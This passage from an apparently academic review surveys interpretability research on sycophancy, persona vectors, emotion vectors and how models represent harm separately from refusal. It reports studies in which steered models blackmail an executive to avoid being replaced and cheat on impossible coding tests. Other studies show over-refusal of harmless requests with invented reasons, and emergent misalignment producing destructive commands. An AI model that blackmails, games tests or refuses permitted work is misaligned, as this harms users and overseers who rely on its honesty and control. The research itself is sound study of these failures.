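| 5 | 5 | Sycophantic agreement |
| 6 | 6 | Genuine agreement |
| 5 | 6 | Correct disagreement |
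| 6 | 5 | Incorrect disagreement |

A model that repeats a false claim may simply not know the answer. To exclude such cases, the researchers first put each question to the model without a user's opinion. They kept it only if the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and

$$\log p(y^\star) - \log p(y') \ge 1$$

where $y^\star$ is the right answer and $y'$ is the most probable wrong one. The inequality means that the model gives the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of its nearest rival.

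To study praise, the researchers added remarks such as "You are brilliant" to some answers. They introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so praise over 18 − 12 was plainly excessive. They added lukewarm remarks such as "That's a passable question" to other answers so that the praise direction would not track every comment about the user.

In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost the same in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. They begin to diverge around layer 10 and are nearly perpendicular by layer 25, where the cosine is about 0.07. After layer 30 they partly converge again. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both in all layers. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

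In both kinds of agreement the model repeats the user's number, and simply copying it wouldn't require telling the two kinds apart. The later layers do distinguish them, so the model seems to represent 5 as wrong even when its answer endorses it. This makes sycophantic agreement look less like an honest mistake, but it doesn't explain why the model agrees. The direction may also represent something simpler than sycophancy, such as whether the sentence is false. When it answered on its own, Qwen almost never agreed with a false claim in these tests, so the direction comes from examples where the agreement was scripted.

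Steering gave more direct evidence that the three behaviours are separate. The table shows how much each direction changed its own behaviour and the most it changed either of the other two, in percentage points averaged over layers.

| Direction | Qwen3 30B: own behaviour | Qwen3 30B: others | Llama 3.1 8B: own behaviour | Llama 3.1 8B: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
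| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the other two behaviours' directions from the activations. But the test of praise was narrow, since the model only had to complete the phrase "you are" and a classifier labelled the adjective as flattering or not.

The effects were also much smaller on more natural questions. In one example, a user asks what is underneath Denver Airport and suggests a secret military base. Before steering, Qwen agreed with such misinformation 49.8% of the time. Strong steering along the sycophantic direction changed this rate only to 52.7% one way and 45.3% the other, though it hardly affected agreement with true claims.

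Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that an average over mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour in the mixture, so one vector can change several separate behaviours at once. "Sycophancy" therefore need not be a single trait, even though other researchers had already steered it with a single vector.

Sycophancy can't always be separated from agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a difference-in-means direction that captured agreement of both kinds. With neutrally worded prompts, steering against it cut the model's agreement with correct statements of hard facts by 30%. The same model agreed sycophantically 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral, and 2% when it was addressed as an expert exchange. A stable desire to please should not depend so heavily on the tone of the prompt.

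### Facts and opinions

Sycophantic agreement may itself be more than one trait. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In each conversation, the user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or takes a more neutral view. The user then objects without an argument, using a stock phrase such as "That's plain wrong". The researchers recorded whether the model gave in, and built a probe and a steering vector from each kind of case.

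Each probe and vector was then tested on the other kind of sycophancy. The probe scores below give the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic reply above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors | +0.84 | −0.11 |
| Factual cases: factual probe / opinion probe | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
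| Opinion cases: opinion probe / factual probe | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.61 |
| Largest change in factual sycophancy: factual vector / opinion vector | 68 / 64 points | 22 / 11 points |
| Largest change in opinion sycophancy: opinion vector / factual vector | 80 / 82 points | 59 / 19 points |

In Gemma the two kinds of capitulation have almost the same representation, and either vector controls both, whereas in Llama they are largely separate. Steering Llama with both vectors at once cut opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined vector. Two models can therefore show the same sycophantic behaviour but have different internal structures, so a finding about one model's "sycophancy direction" may not hold for another.

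Gemma's sycophancy on facts and on opinions may share a direction partly because Gemma words both in similar ways. A classifier that saw only the text of Gemma's replies, not its activations, scored 0.97 on factual cases and 0.91 on opinions, almost as well as the probes. Gemma tends to capitulate with phrases such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" If it uses them for both facts and opinions, the shared direction could partly reflect this wording, just as repeated use of "I'm sorry" can make refusal more compact.

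Gemma gave way at different rates in disputes about facts and opinions, even though the two behaviours share a direction in the model. Among replies that clearly gave way or stood firm, it gave way in 74% of factual disputes but only 26% of disputes about opinions. Llama, which represents the two behaviours separately, gave way in 34% and 44% respectively. Something besides the shared state must therefore affect how often Gemma gives way.

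### Whether the user's reaction matters

If a desire for approval drives sycophancy, sycophancy should weaken when the user won't see the answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models answered multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong option. They were told either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's mistake shifted their answers by about the same amount in both conditions. The models could distinguish the two conditions, since they used the difference in a separate task where the best choice depended on who was reading.

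The source of the claim mattered more. A wrong answer from a textbook or an expert swayed the models far more often than the same answer from the user, and when a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, the models tended to side with the professor. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is largely a failure to weigh evidence correctly, in which the model gives too much weight to the user's unsupported assertion. A model could make this mistake without caring what the user thinks of it.

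The models gave the user's word slightly more weight than an unnamed friend's, so a wish to please may have played some part. The test was also unlikely to elicit such a wish, because the models could reply only with a letter and had been told that their score depended on accuracy. Training on users' approval may also have produced a habit of deferring that persists when the user is absent, which is different from a present desire for approval. An employee used to agreeing with her boss might similarly go on doing so in an anonymous survey.

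Shapira and colleagues also took the 1,000 of Llama 3.1 8B's billions of weights that most supported factual sycophancy and set them to zero. On new questions, the model then gave way to the user 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. It also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. But its flattery barely changed. It gave overly positive feedback on users' work 49.4% of the time before and 49.9% after, and adopted users' framing of subjective matters 91% of the time in both cases. If a single desire to please caused all of these kinds of sycophancy, we would expect each to fall at least somewhat.

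*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models praise people more than their work and apparent ability warrant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning but 0.3% of replies about chemistry. On mathematics and science questions, GPT-5.4 praised users of every ability level at nearly the same rate, between 55% and 60%, whereas a person trying to please would presumably tailor compliments to the listener. But GPT-5.4's rate of excessive praise roughly doubled, from 7.1% to 15.2%, when the user added "What do you think?" The model may be responding to a request for reassurance, or only to a request for an evaluation.

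Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for the three candidate motives by instructing Gemma 2 9B to play a character who agrees out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They ran each version on 948 socially awkward situations. A language model that read only the replies identified the condition about 58% of the time, but the activations separated the three characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards. With no character assigned, Gemma's activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding version in 85% of situations, while its replies most often resembled the approval-seeking one.

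The differences in Gemma's activations may reflect the different wording of the characters' instructions rather than private anxiety about conflict. When the researchers dropped the characters and varied the social pressure instead, a probe still separated the three modes with 96.7% accuracy, although these situations differed in wording too. Removing each mode's directions changed the model's output by less than 7%. Jain and colleagues treat the names as labels and don't claim that the model feels warmth or fear. They also found that the three modes share a dominant direction and differ mainly in smaller components, so a broader trait remains possible.

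### Borrowed characters

If sycophancy were part of a broader trait, such as reluctance to challenge people, researchers might reduce it without targeting it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) tried this with ready-made persona vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Each vector came from comparing a model's activations while playing the role with its activations as the default assistant, without using examples chosen to show sycophancy.

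They compared these with a vector built for the purpose from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. The test used 300 philosophical questions, in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. Each question appeared with the options in both orders, because Gemma 2 27B strongly preferred option A. The measure of sycophancy was

$$s = \log p(\text{answer that matches the user}) - \log p(\text{other answer})$$

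Before steering, $s$ averaged 1.01 in Gemma and 3.00 in Qwen 3 32B. The table shows how much each vector changed it.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Random (average of ten) | −0.15 | −0.76 |

Steering towards the three roles produced, on average, 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. It didn't make Qwen disagree with everything. In a small check, Qwen still gave the right answer on all 16 true and false factual claims when steered towards Skeptic or Judge.

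The role vectors were almost perpendicular to the targeted vector, which points towards sycophancy, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma the cosines were zero or slightly positive, so adding a role vector moved the activations towards sycophancy along the targeted direction only slightly or not at all, yet the model agreed less. The effect must have begun along other directions in the activations, though it may have affected the same later computations.

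We could explain this by a general readiness to challenge people, which sceptics, judges and devil's advocates share. Several results count against that explanation:

- Steering Gemma towards Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator should then have increased agreement, but $s$ rose by only 0.03 on average.
- Two more critical roles, Scientist and Contrarian, reduced sycophancy in Gemma when the researchers steered towards them, and in Qwen when they steered away.
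- Random vectors produced well over a third of the roles' average effect in Qwen, so some of that effect may come from disturbing the model at all.

The experiment also measured only agreement with philosophical opinions. To find a single trait behind the separate behaviours, researchers would have to test whether the Skeptic vector also makes a model praise less lavishly and give up correct answers less easily when challenged.

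Instructing a model to play agreeable characters gives a similarly mixed result. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 13 small models play 275 characters each. In nine models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, with a correlation as high as 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-OSS 20B the correlation was −0.48. Early results in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) suggest a link to extraversion instead, because its vector was the closest to the sycophancy vector. If there is a broader trait behind sycophancy, researchers have not yet agreed on which one, and it may vary between models.

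### One value acting through several mechanisms

Separate mechanisms do not rule out a single value. A waiter who wants a good tip may compliment a guest's choice of wine, agree with his opinion of the chef and give in when he disputes the bill. These take different skills, and a sore throat might stop the waiter from giving compliments but not from amending the bill, even though he wants the tip just as much.

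In a simple model of this kind, let $v$ be the strength of a desire to please, and let $A$ and $P$ be the tendencies to agree and to praise:

$$A = av + e_A \qquad P = bv + e_P$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the desire's influence on each tendency, and $e_A$ and $e_P$ are everything else that affects them. Steering along the agreement direction increases $A$ without changing $P$, whether or not $v$ exists. Independent steering therefore shows that agreement and praise are separate at the point where researchers intervene, but they could still share an earlier cause $v$, and changing $v$ would change both.

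A representationalist then has to find $v$. Vennemeyer and colleagues examined the early layers, which seem the natural place to look, and found a signal shared only by the two kinds of agreement, with praise already separate. However, their exchanges were scripted so that praise varied independently of agreement, which may have hidden a common cause. A better search would use replies in which the model was free to flatter, agree or do neither.

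An interpretationist would ask whether a desire to please predicts the model's behaviour. So far it predicts poorly, because models still defer when the user cannot see the answer, and their praise depends little on who receives it. These results are stronger evidence against a single desire to please than the perpendicular directions are. But they come from different models and tasks, and none of them tests whether a model would change its methods to suit the user.

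Such a test could use a user who mentions in passing that she left her last tutor because he never told her when she was wrong, and then shares an essay with an obvious flaw. If a single tendency to seek approval drives both agreement and praise, the model should praise less and object more without being instructed to do either, whereas separate habits of agreeing and praising would probably continue unchanged. If the remark changed both behaviours, researchers could look for an internal state that it had altered and test whether changing that state directly had the same effect.

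## Whether persona vectors describe the model or the character it plays

Researchers derived the Skeptic and Judge vectors, which made models less sycophantic, by telling models to play those characters. They derive vectors for malice and sycophancy in nearly the same way, by instructing a model to be malicious or to flatter. A malice vector could therefore describe the model, the assistant it plays by default, or only a villain it can play on request.

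### How a persona vector is made

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, used their method on two chat models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To make a vector for malice, which both groups call "evil", researchers take these steps:

1. From a description of the trait, they write five pairs of instructions. One of each pair tells the model to be malicious, and the other tells it not to be.
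2. They write 20 questions that a malicious character would probably answer differently.
3. They put every question to the model under every instruction, which gives 5 × 2 × 20 = 200 replies.
4. They average the model's activations over all the tokens of each reply.
5. They subtract the average for the ordinary replies from the average for the malicious ones.

The last step is again to take a difference in means. The activations are recorded while the model writes in character, rather than at the end of a request as they are for the refusal direction, so a persona vector may reflect the character's style as well as any motive.

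To test the vector, researchers steer the model with it on 20 new questions. A second language model then scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence. For every trait except hallucination, Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering could make the writing incoherent while lowering scores on a general-knowledge test by no more than 0.5%. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an intervention, such as removing the refusal direction, has left the rest of a model intact.

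### What training does to a character

Researchers can use a persona vector to monitor a model, by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector as it writes, and to predict how training will change its behaviour. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a model that learned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes every file in a folder. When researchers later asked whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler. In experiments of this kind, training moves a model's activations along the evil vector, and subtracting the vector suppresses the bad behaviour.

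Training changes a model's weights, whereas steering changes its activations, but the two can have the same effect. A small add-on to the network can learn to add a constant vector $b$ to the residual stream at every token. If

$$b = \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the persona vector, the trained model is the same as a steered one.

Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment by asking what sort of character would write the training text. Someone who puts security holes in a user's code without being asked is probably malicious or incompetent, so training on such code makes the assistant more like that person. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it is a sign of obedience, and training on it does not make the model broadly misaligned. The code hardly differs between the two cases, so the effect seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer.

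Persona vectors may also track things other than character. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) measured the activity of persona vectors while four models reasoned, and found that changes in this activity helped predict whether an answer would be correct. Those changes could reflect the difficulty of the question as easily as a trait.

### A vector for any character

Izawa and colleagues made vectors for six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and being a "loser", meaning chronically helpless. They had GPT-5 write new instructions for the last two.

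Presumably no developer has tried to train a helpless assistant. The loser vector exists because the model has learned from human text how helpless people talk. If any character that someone can describe has a vector, the existence of a malice vector shows only that the model can play a malicious character. To learn about the model itself, we have to measure where its activations normally lie along the vector, what moves them, and whether they return afterwards.

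In each of the two models, the same three attention heads in one layer also contributed most to all six trait vectors. When Izawa and colleagues switched off heads of this kind in Qwen, the model expressed the traits it was instructed to show much less, but its coherence and general knowledge hardly changed. Because the same heads contribute to both humour and malice, they seem to help the model adopt a manner rather than store any particular value.

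### What an "evil" vector represents

Researchers name a persona vector after the instructions used to produce it, and the name may describe it poorly. One informal experiment tested whether Qwen 2.5 7B could describe its own evil vector. Replies steered with the vector scored about 93 out of 100 for evil, but the steered model's answers about itself were muddled. The unsteered model was therefore taught a new word by training only the numbers that represent that word, using text the model had written under steering. When asked what the word meant, the model described something close to existential dread, with a little evil mixed in.

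Other results from the experiment support that description. When the model followed an instruction to be dreadful but not evil, its replies lay about as far along the evil vector as the steered ones, but they scored only 19 for evil. The word for the sycophancy vector turned out to mean warmth. By contrast, a word trained on the original malicious replies, which the model had written without steering, turned out to mean something plainly evil. The evil vector therefore seems to have captured something the instructions did not ask for. The experiment used only one small model, though, and a single word may capture only part of what a vector does.

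The evil vector also seems to produce theatrical evil. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model whose output expresses a wish for "domination" and the view that "resistance is futile" when its activations lie far along the vector. Villains in films talk like this and real malicious people seldom do, so the vector is better evidence of a stock character than of a motive.

### The assistant among other characters

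Lu and colleagues wanted to find out where the default assistant stands among the characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role. They then discarded out-of-character replies and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

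The roles differed most along a direction that was much the same in all three models. Reviewers, evaluators and consultants lay towards one end, and ghosts and bards towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional extreme. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the roles.

Much of the axis seems to exist before post-training creates the assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axes of two chat models and used them to steer base models, which have only been pre-trained. The steered models wrote more often as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants, and less often about a religious purpose. Post-training seems to have built the assistant largely from human characters that the model could already write.

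The researchers tested whether models stay in character by having other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character while helping with code and writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional troubles or questioned them about their own nature. In one conversation, Qwen promised a simulated user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever," and missed a possible reference to suicide.

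The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models' positions depended mostly on what the user had just written, whereas we expect a person's character to carry over from one remark to the next.

Models were more likely to comply with a harmful request when they were further from the assistant (correlations between 0.39 and 0.52). The kind of character also mattered, because models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, though both characters are about equally far from the assistant.

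Lu and colleagues also tried to hold models in character, with a rule that acts only when the activation $h$ drifts too far:

$$h \leftarrow h - \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)\,v$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector along the axis and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the rule adds $2v$ to an activation at position 3 and leaves one at position 6 unchanged. The rule cut Qwen's and Llama's harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

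How harmless these models are therefore depends partly on which character they are playing, as we would expect if the value belonged to the assistant and not to the whole network. The axis seems to differ from the refusal direction, because when the researchers steered models towards the assistant, the models usually gave a harmless version of the answer instead of refusing.

### Emotions shared between speakers

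Those three models were well behind the best of their time. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had it write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word. They averaged the model's activations on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral text vary most.

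The resulting vectors respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. For example, the "terrified" vector was more active when a cheerful user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 mg.

Steering with the vectors changed what the model did. In one test, an earlier version of the model managed a company's email and learned that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In another, the model had to write code that would pass tests no legitimate solution could pass. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail in the first test and cheated in the second when steered with a vector 5% as long as a typical activation.

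| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

When steering towards desperation made the model cheat, its text showed no clear sign of emotion. This partly answers Paul de Font-Reaulx's concern that steered behaviour is too clearly tied to a vector's meaning to explain much. Steering towards "loving" also made the model more sycophantic, which fits the description of the sycophancy vector as warmth.

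To find out whose emotions the vectors represent, Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant felt different things. They found one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other party's. Both sets were almost the same whether the speaker was the human or the assistant, and renaming the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. They found no significant representations specific to the assistant, though they could not rule them out.

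The researchers also did not find a lasting mood. The vectors represent the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to write. A probe trained to detect a speaker's underlying emotion worked on dialogues like those in its training data, but on ordinary documents it responded to passages with little emotional content. The model may instead use its attention heads to retrieve earlier emotions when they are relevant.

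### Whose value it would be

The same fear vector can be active whether the frightened party is the user, the assistant or a character in a story. Similarly, when the model adopts an evil persona, the preference vector follows that persona's preferences. If such vectors are part of a value, the value might belong to the network, to the assistant that post-training produces, to an agent that exists for one conversation, or to nobody.

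The reuse of representations is hardest to reconcile with the view that the traits belong to the network. If the network were malicious whenever its malice vector was active, it would become malicious when it read a crime novel and stop when it read a recipe. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers, and Goldstein and Lederman, reject the whole model as the owner of beliefs and desires for a related reason, that it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set. Still, reuse doesn't rule out the network having values of its own. A novelist uses one understanding of jealousy for all her characters and also has her own values, which may show in what she chooses to write.

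Marks and colleagues looked for preferences outside the assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message saying that the assistant would solve a problem about dice if a coin came up heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the model also favoured the outcome with the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each outcome about a 50% probability.

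Since the assistant was not speaking, the network might have a preference of its own, or it might have learned that conversations involving this assistant tend to go the way the assistant would like. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations give much evidence either way.

They also describe how a network could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. One character might care about poetry and another about football, but the system as a whole would pursue engagement. No character's persona vector would reveal this goal, so researchers would have to study how the model selects its characters.

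Marks and colleagues think it makes more sense to attribute beliefs, goals and values to the assistant character than to the network. The assistant can have values of its own even if the network uses the same vectors to represent other characters. A reader understands Othello's jealousy and Iago's with the same concept, but each man's jealousy is his own. Similarly, a concern for patients would be the assistant's if it reliably guided what the assistant did. Post-training also seems to give the assistant its own preferences without building new parts of the network for them. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's preferences among 64 activities were much like those of its base model, except that post-training made it less inclined towards unsafe and misaligned ones.

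Iago envies no one, because he is a fictional character, and the same may be true of the assistant a model plays. Sofroniew and colleagues object to dismissing their findings as "just" character simulation, because models do their work by playing the assistant, and the emotion vectors change what the assistant does. This shows that the representations have real effects, but a script also affects what an actor does, and the hatred in it belongs to nobody. An interpretationist could accept the assistant as a real agent if its values predicted its behaviour well enough. Scheffler's account also requires emotions, and a representation of desperation might be only part of the script rather than an emotion that anyone has.

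Beckmann and Butlin think a persona could help distinguish one mind from another if it is a stable character that we can recognise when it returns. Many of the 275 roles may fail this test. The default assistant and the evil character that appears after narrow training are better candidates. The evil character recurs without anyone asking for it. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether a persona counts as one mind throughout a model or as a separate mind in each conversation.

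Simon Goldstein defends a view he and Levinstein considered, that each conversation is its own agent. He thinks much talk of role play comes from mistakenly looking for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. Shared representations fit this view well, since agents that run on the same weights would naturally represent things in the same way.

Beckmann and Butlin support a similar view with details of how models work. By the 101st token of a text, attention in Llama 3 70B has 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. These links can carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the next line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it would have to process the text again from the start and might aim for a different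 word. Beckmann and Butlin would then count two minds in one conversation.

A conversation may still be too large a unit. The fear vector can respond to the user's fear in one message and the assistant's in the next, and we would not say that the same agent was afraid both times. The character can also change partway through. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had moved back towards the assistant character. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs. Goldstein could say that one agent had changed its values and was changing them back, but it seems more natural to say that one character had replaced another.

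Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting owner. In Beckmann and Butlin's account of his argument, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to sustain a mind. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, call this view illusionism. Illusionists hold that the characters are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. The reuse of vectors gives this view some support, because we can explain what a shared vector does without saying whose it is.

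Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more information from step to step than the transcript does. Projection also cannot explain the blackmail results, since the desperation vector would have had the same effect if nobody had read the emails. An illusionist can accept that the vector is a real cause of the behaviour and still deny that it is anyone's desperation. More steering experiments would not refute this position, because they would only reveal more causes of behaviour.

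A better test would set the assistant's values against those of a character it is writing. Suppose a user asks for a thriller narrated by a poisoner, and the assistant writes a narrator who gloats over his methods but never gives a usable dose. The narrator has no reason to leave out the dose, so the omission must come from something else. Researchers could look for an internal state that is active across the assistant's stories, code and advice, whichever character is speaking, and test whether suppressing it leads the narrator to give a usable dose.

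Even then, the state might not belong to the assistant. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered recipe for anthrax, with no user or assistant in the text, and its continuation always changed the subject. Post-training may have given the network a filter that blocks dangerous details in any text. If so, leaving out such details would not show that the assistant cares about anyone's safety.

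## Whether models represent things as good or bad, or only decide what to say

A filter can keep dangerous details out of any text without representing danger as bad. A model that valued people's safety would have to represent the harm in a request separately from the decision to refuse, and that harm would have to count against the request. Several chat models seem to represent harm separately from refusal, but it is harder to show that the harm counts against the request.

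### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2. Chat software adds a fixed template of a few tokens after each user request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Refusal depends partly on this template. Without it, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of harmful requests instead of 96%. The drop was smaller in Llama 2 (from 100% to 85.3%) and Qwen 2 (from 98% to 81.3%).

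The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template. At each position they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_R$) and for harmless requests that it accepted ($\mu_A$). They then scored other requests by

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_R) - \cos(h, \mu_A)$$

which is positive when the activation $h$ is closer to the refused harmful requests.

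The informative cases are the models' mistakes, because there harm and refusal come apart. Llama 3, for example, refused to explain how to "strangle options", which is a way of trading shares. At the end of the request, harmless requests that a model wrongly refused were closer on average to the harmless group, and harmful requests that it wrongly accepted were closer to the harmful group. At the end of the template the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. (In Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers.)

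This makes some mistaken refusals look more like reflexes than misunderstandings. When these three models wrongly refused a request, their activations at the end of the request usually resembled those for harmless requests. An alarming word may have triggered the refusal anyway.

Taking the difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two averages only about 0.1. Adding either direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. At the best layer for each, the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of these requests and the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

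Because both directions can cause refusals, Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which the directions would have opposite effects. In their reply-inversion task, they followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "No" usually signals a refusal, but here it is the correct answer for a harmless request.

| Request | Answer without steering | Steering | Effect on the answer |
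|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Towards harmfulness | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from harmfulness | Shifts to "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

The comparison is not perfectly even. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, because adding it to the request alone did little. They also adapted the wording of the question to each model. Still, the opposite effects on harmless requests would be hard to explain if both directions represented the same thing.

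The refusal direction had little effect on the model's judgement of harm, so Gemma's claim that yoga could be dangerous was more likely an invented reason for refusing than a misjudgement.

*HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverged most in the late layers. A model can therefore comply with a harmful request while still representing it as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about requests in languages with little training data.

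Harmfulness directions also vary more with the kind of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen 2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other kinds of harm, while the matching refusal directions averaged 0.89. In the reply-inversion task, steering away from this harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" to every request of that kind, while steering away from the one for political campaigning did so for only 32%.

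A representationalist looking for a separate state for each reason to refuse should therefore look at the harmfulness directions. The pattern also fits the idea that several considerations feed into one refusal signal. But the directions might differ because the requests were about different topics. Steering away from the adult-content direction also worked just as well on the violent and hateful requests. Zhao and colleagues present their work as an existence proof, and the result may not hold for larger models.

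### Recognising a wrong and not caring

Suppose a hospital clerk watches a colleague forge a patient's record. She knows that this is wrong and could hurt the patient, and she would say so if asked. But it doesn't trouble her, she doesn't report it, and she would forge a record herself to save ten minutes. Few people would say that she values patients' safety. Similarly, a model that represents a request as harmful but complies anyway may not value preventing that harm.

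Compliance alone doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to harm. A second clerk might be horrified by the forgery but too frightened of her manager to speak up. We could tell the clerks apart by what they do when reporting is safe, or by whether they quietly check on the patient afterwards. In Llama 3, strengthening the representation of harm usually produced a refusal, so the representation has some influence on what the model does. But a clerk could also recognise and reject requests on a forbidden list without caring why they are there.

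It is also unclear whether a model that recognises harm represents it as bad. Something harmful is bad for someone, but it need not seem bad to whoever recognises the harm. A poisoner has to know which doses are harmful as accurately as a pharmacist does, but takes the harm as a reason to give the dose, while the pharmacist takes it as a reason not to. A representation of the dose as good or bad would therefore differ between them. The reply-inversion task cannot detect this difference, because both would answer "Certainly".

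A probe may separate good things from bad ones without relying on any judgement the model makes about them. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma 2 9B choose a number from 1 to 3 and promised it that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Probes separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly from the first layers, but a method that only counted words also did well, since the prompts contained the words "pain" and "pleasure". Steering in later layers shifted the model's choice between 2 and 3. This is better evidence that the steered representation affects the choice, but that representation could still be a learned association between the word "pain" and avoidance.

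### Measuring what a model prefers

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive representations, such as representing ice cream as cold, from evaluative ones, such as representing it as good. To find an evaluative representation, researchers need cases where the facts about a task stay the same but the model's preference changes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues looked for such cases in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B.

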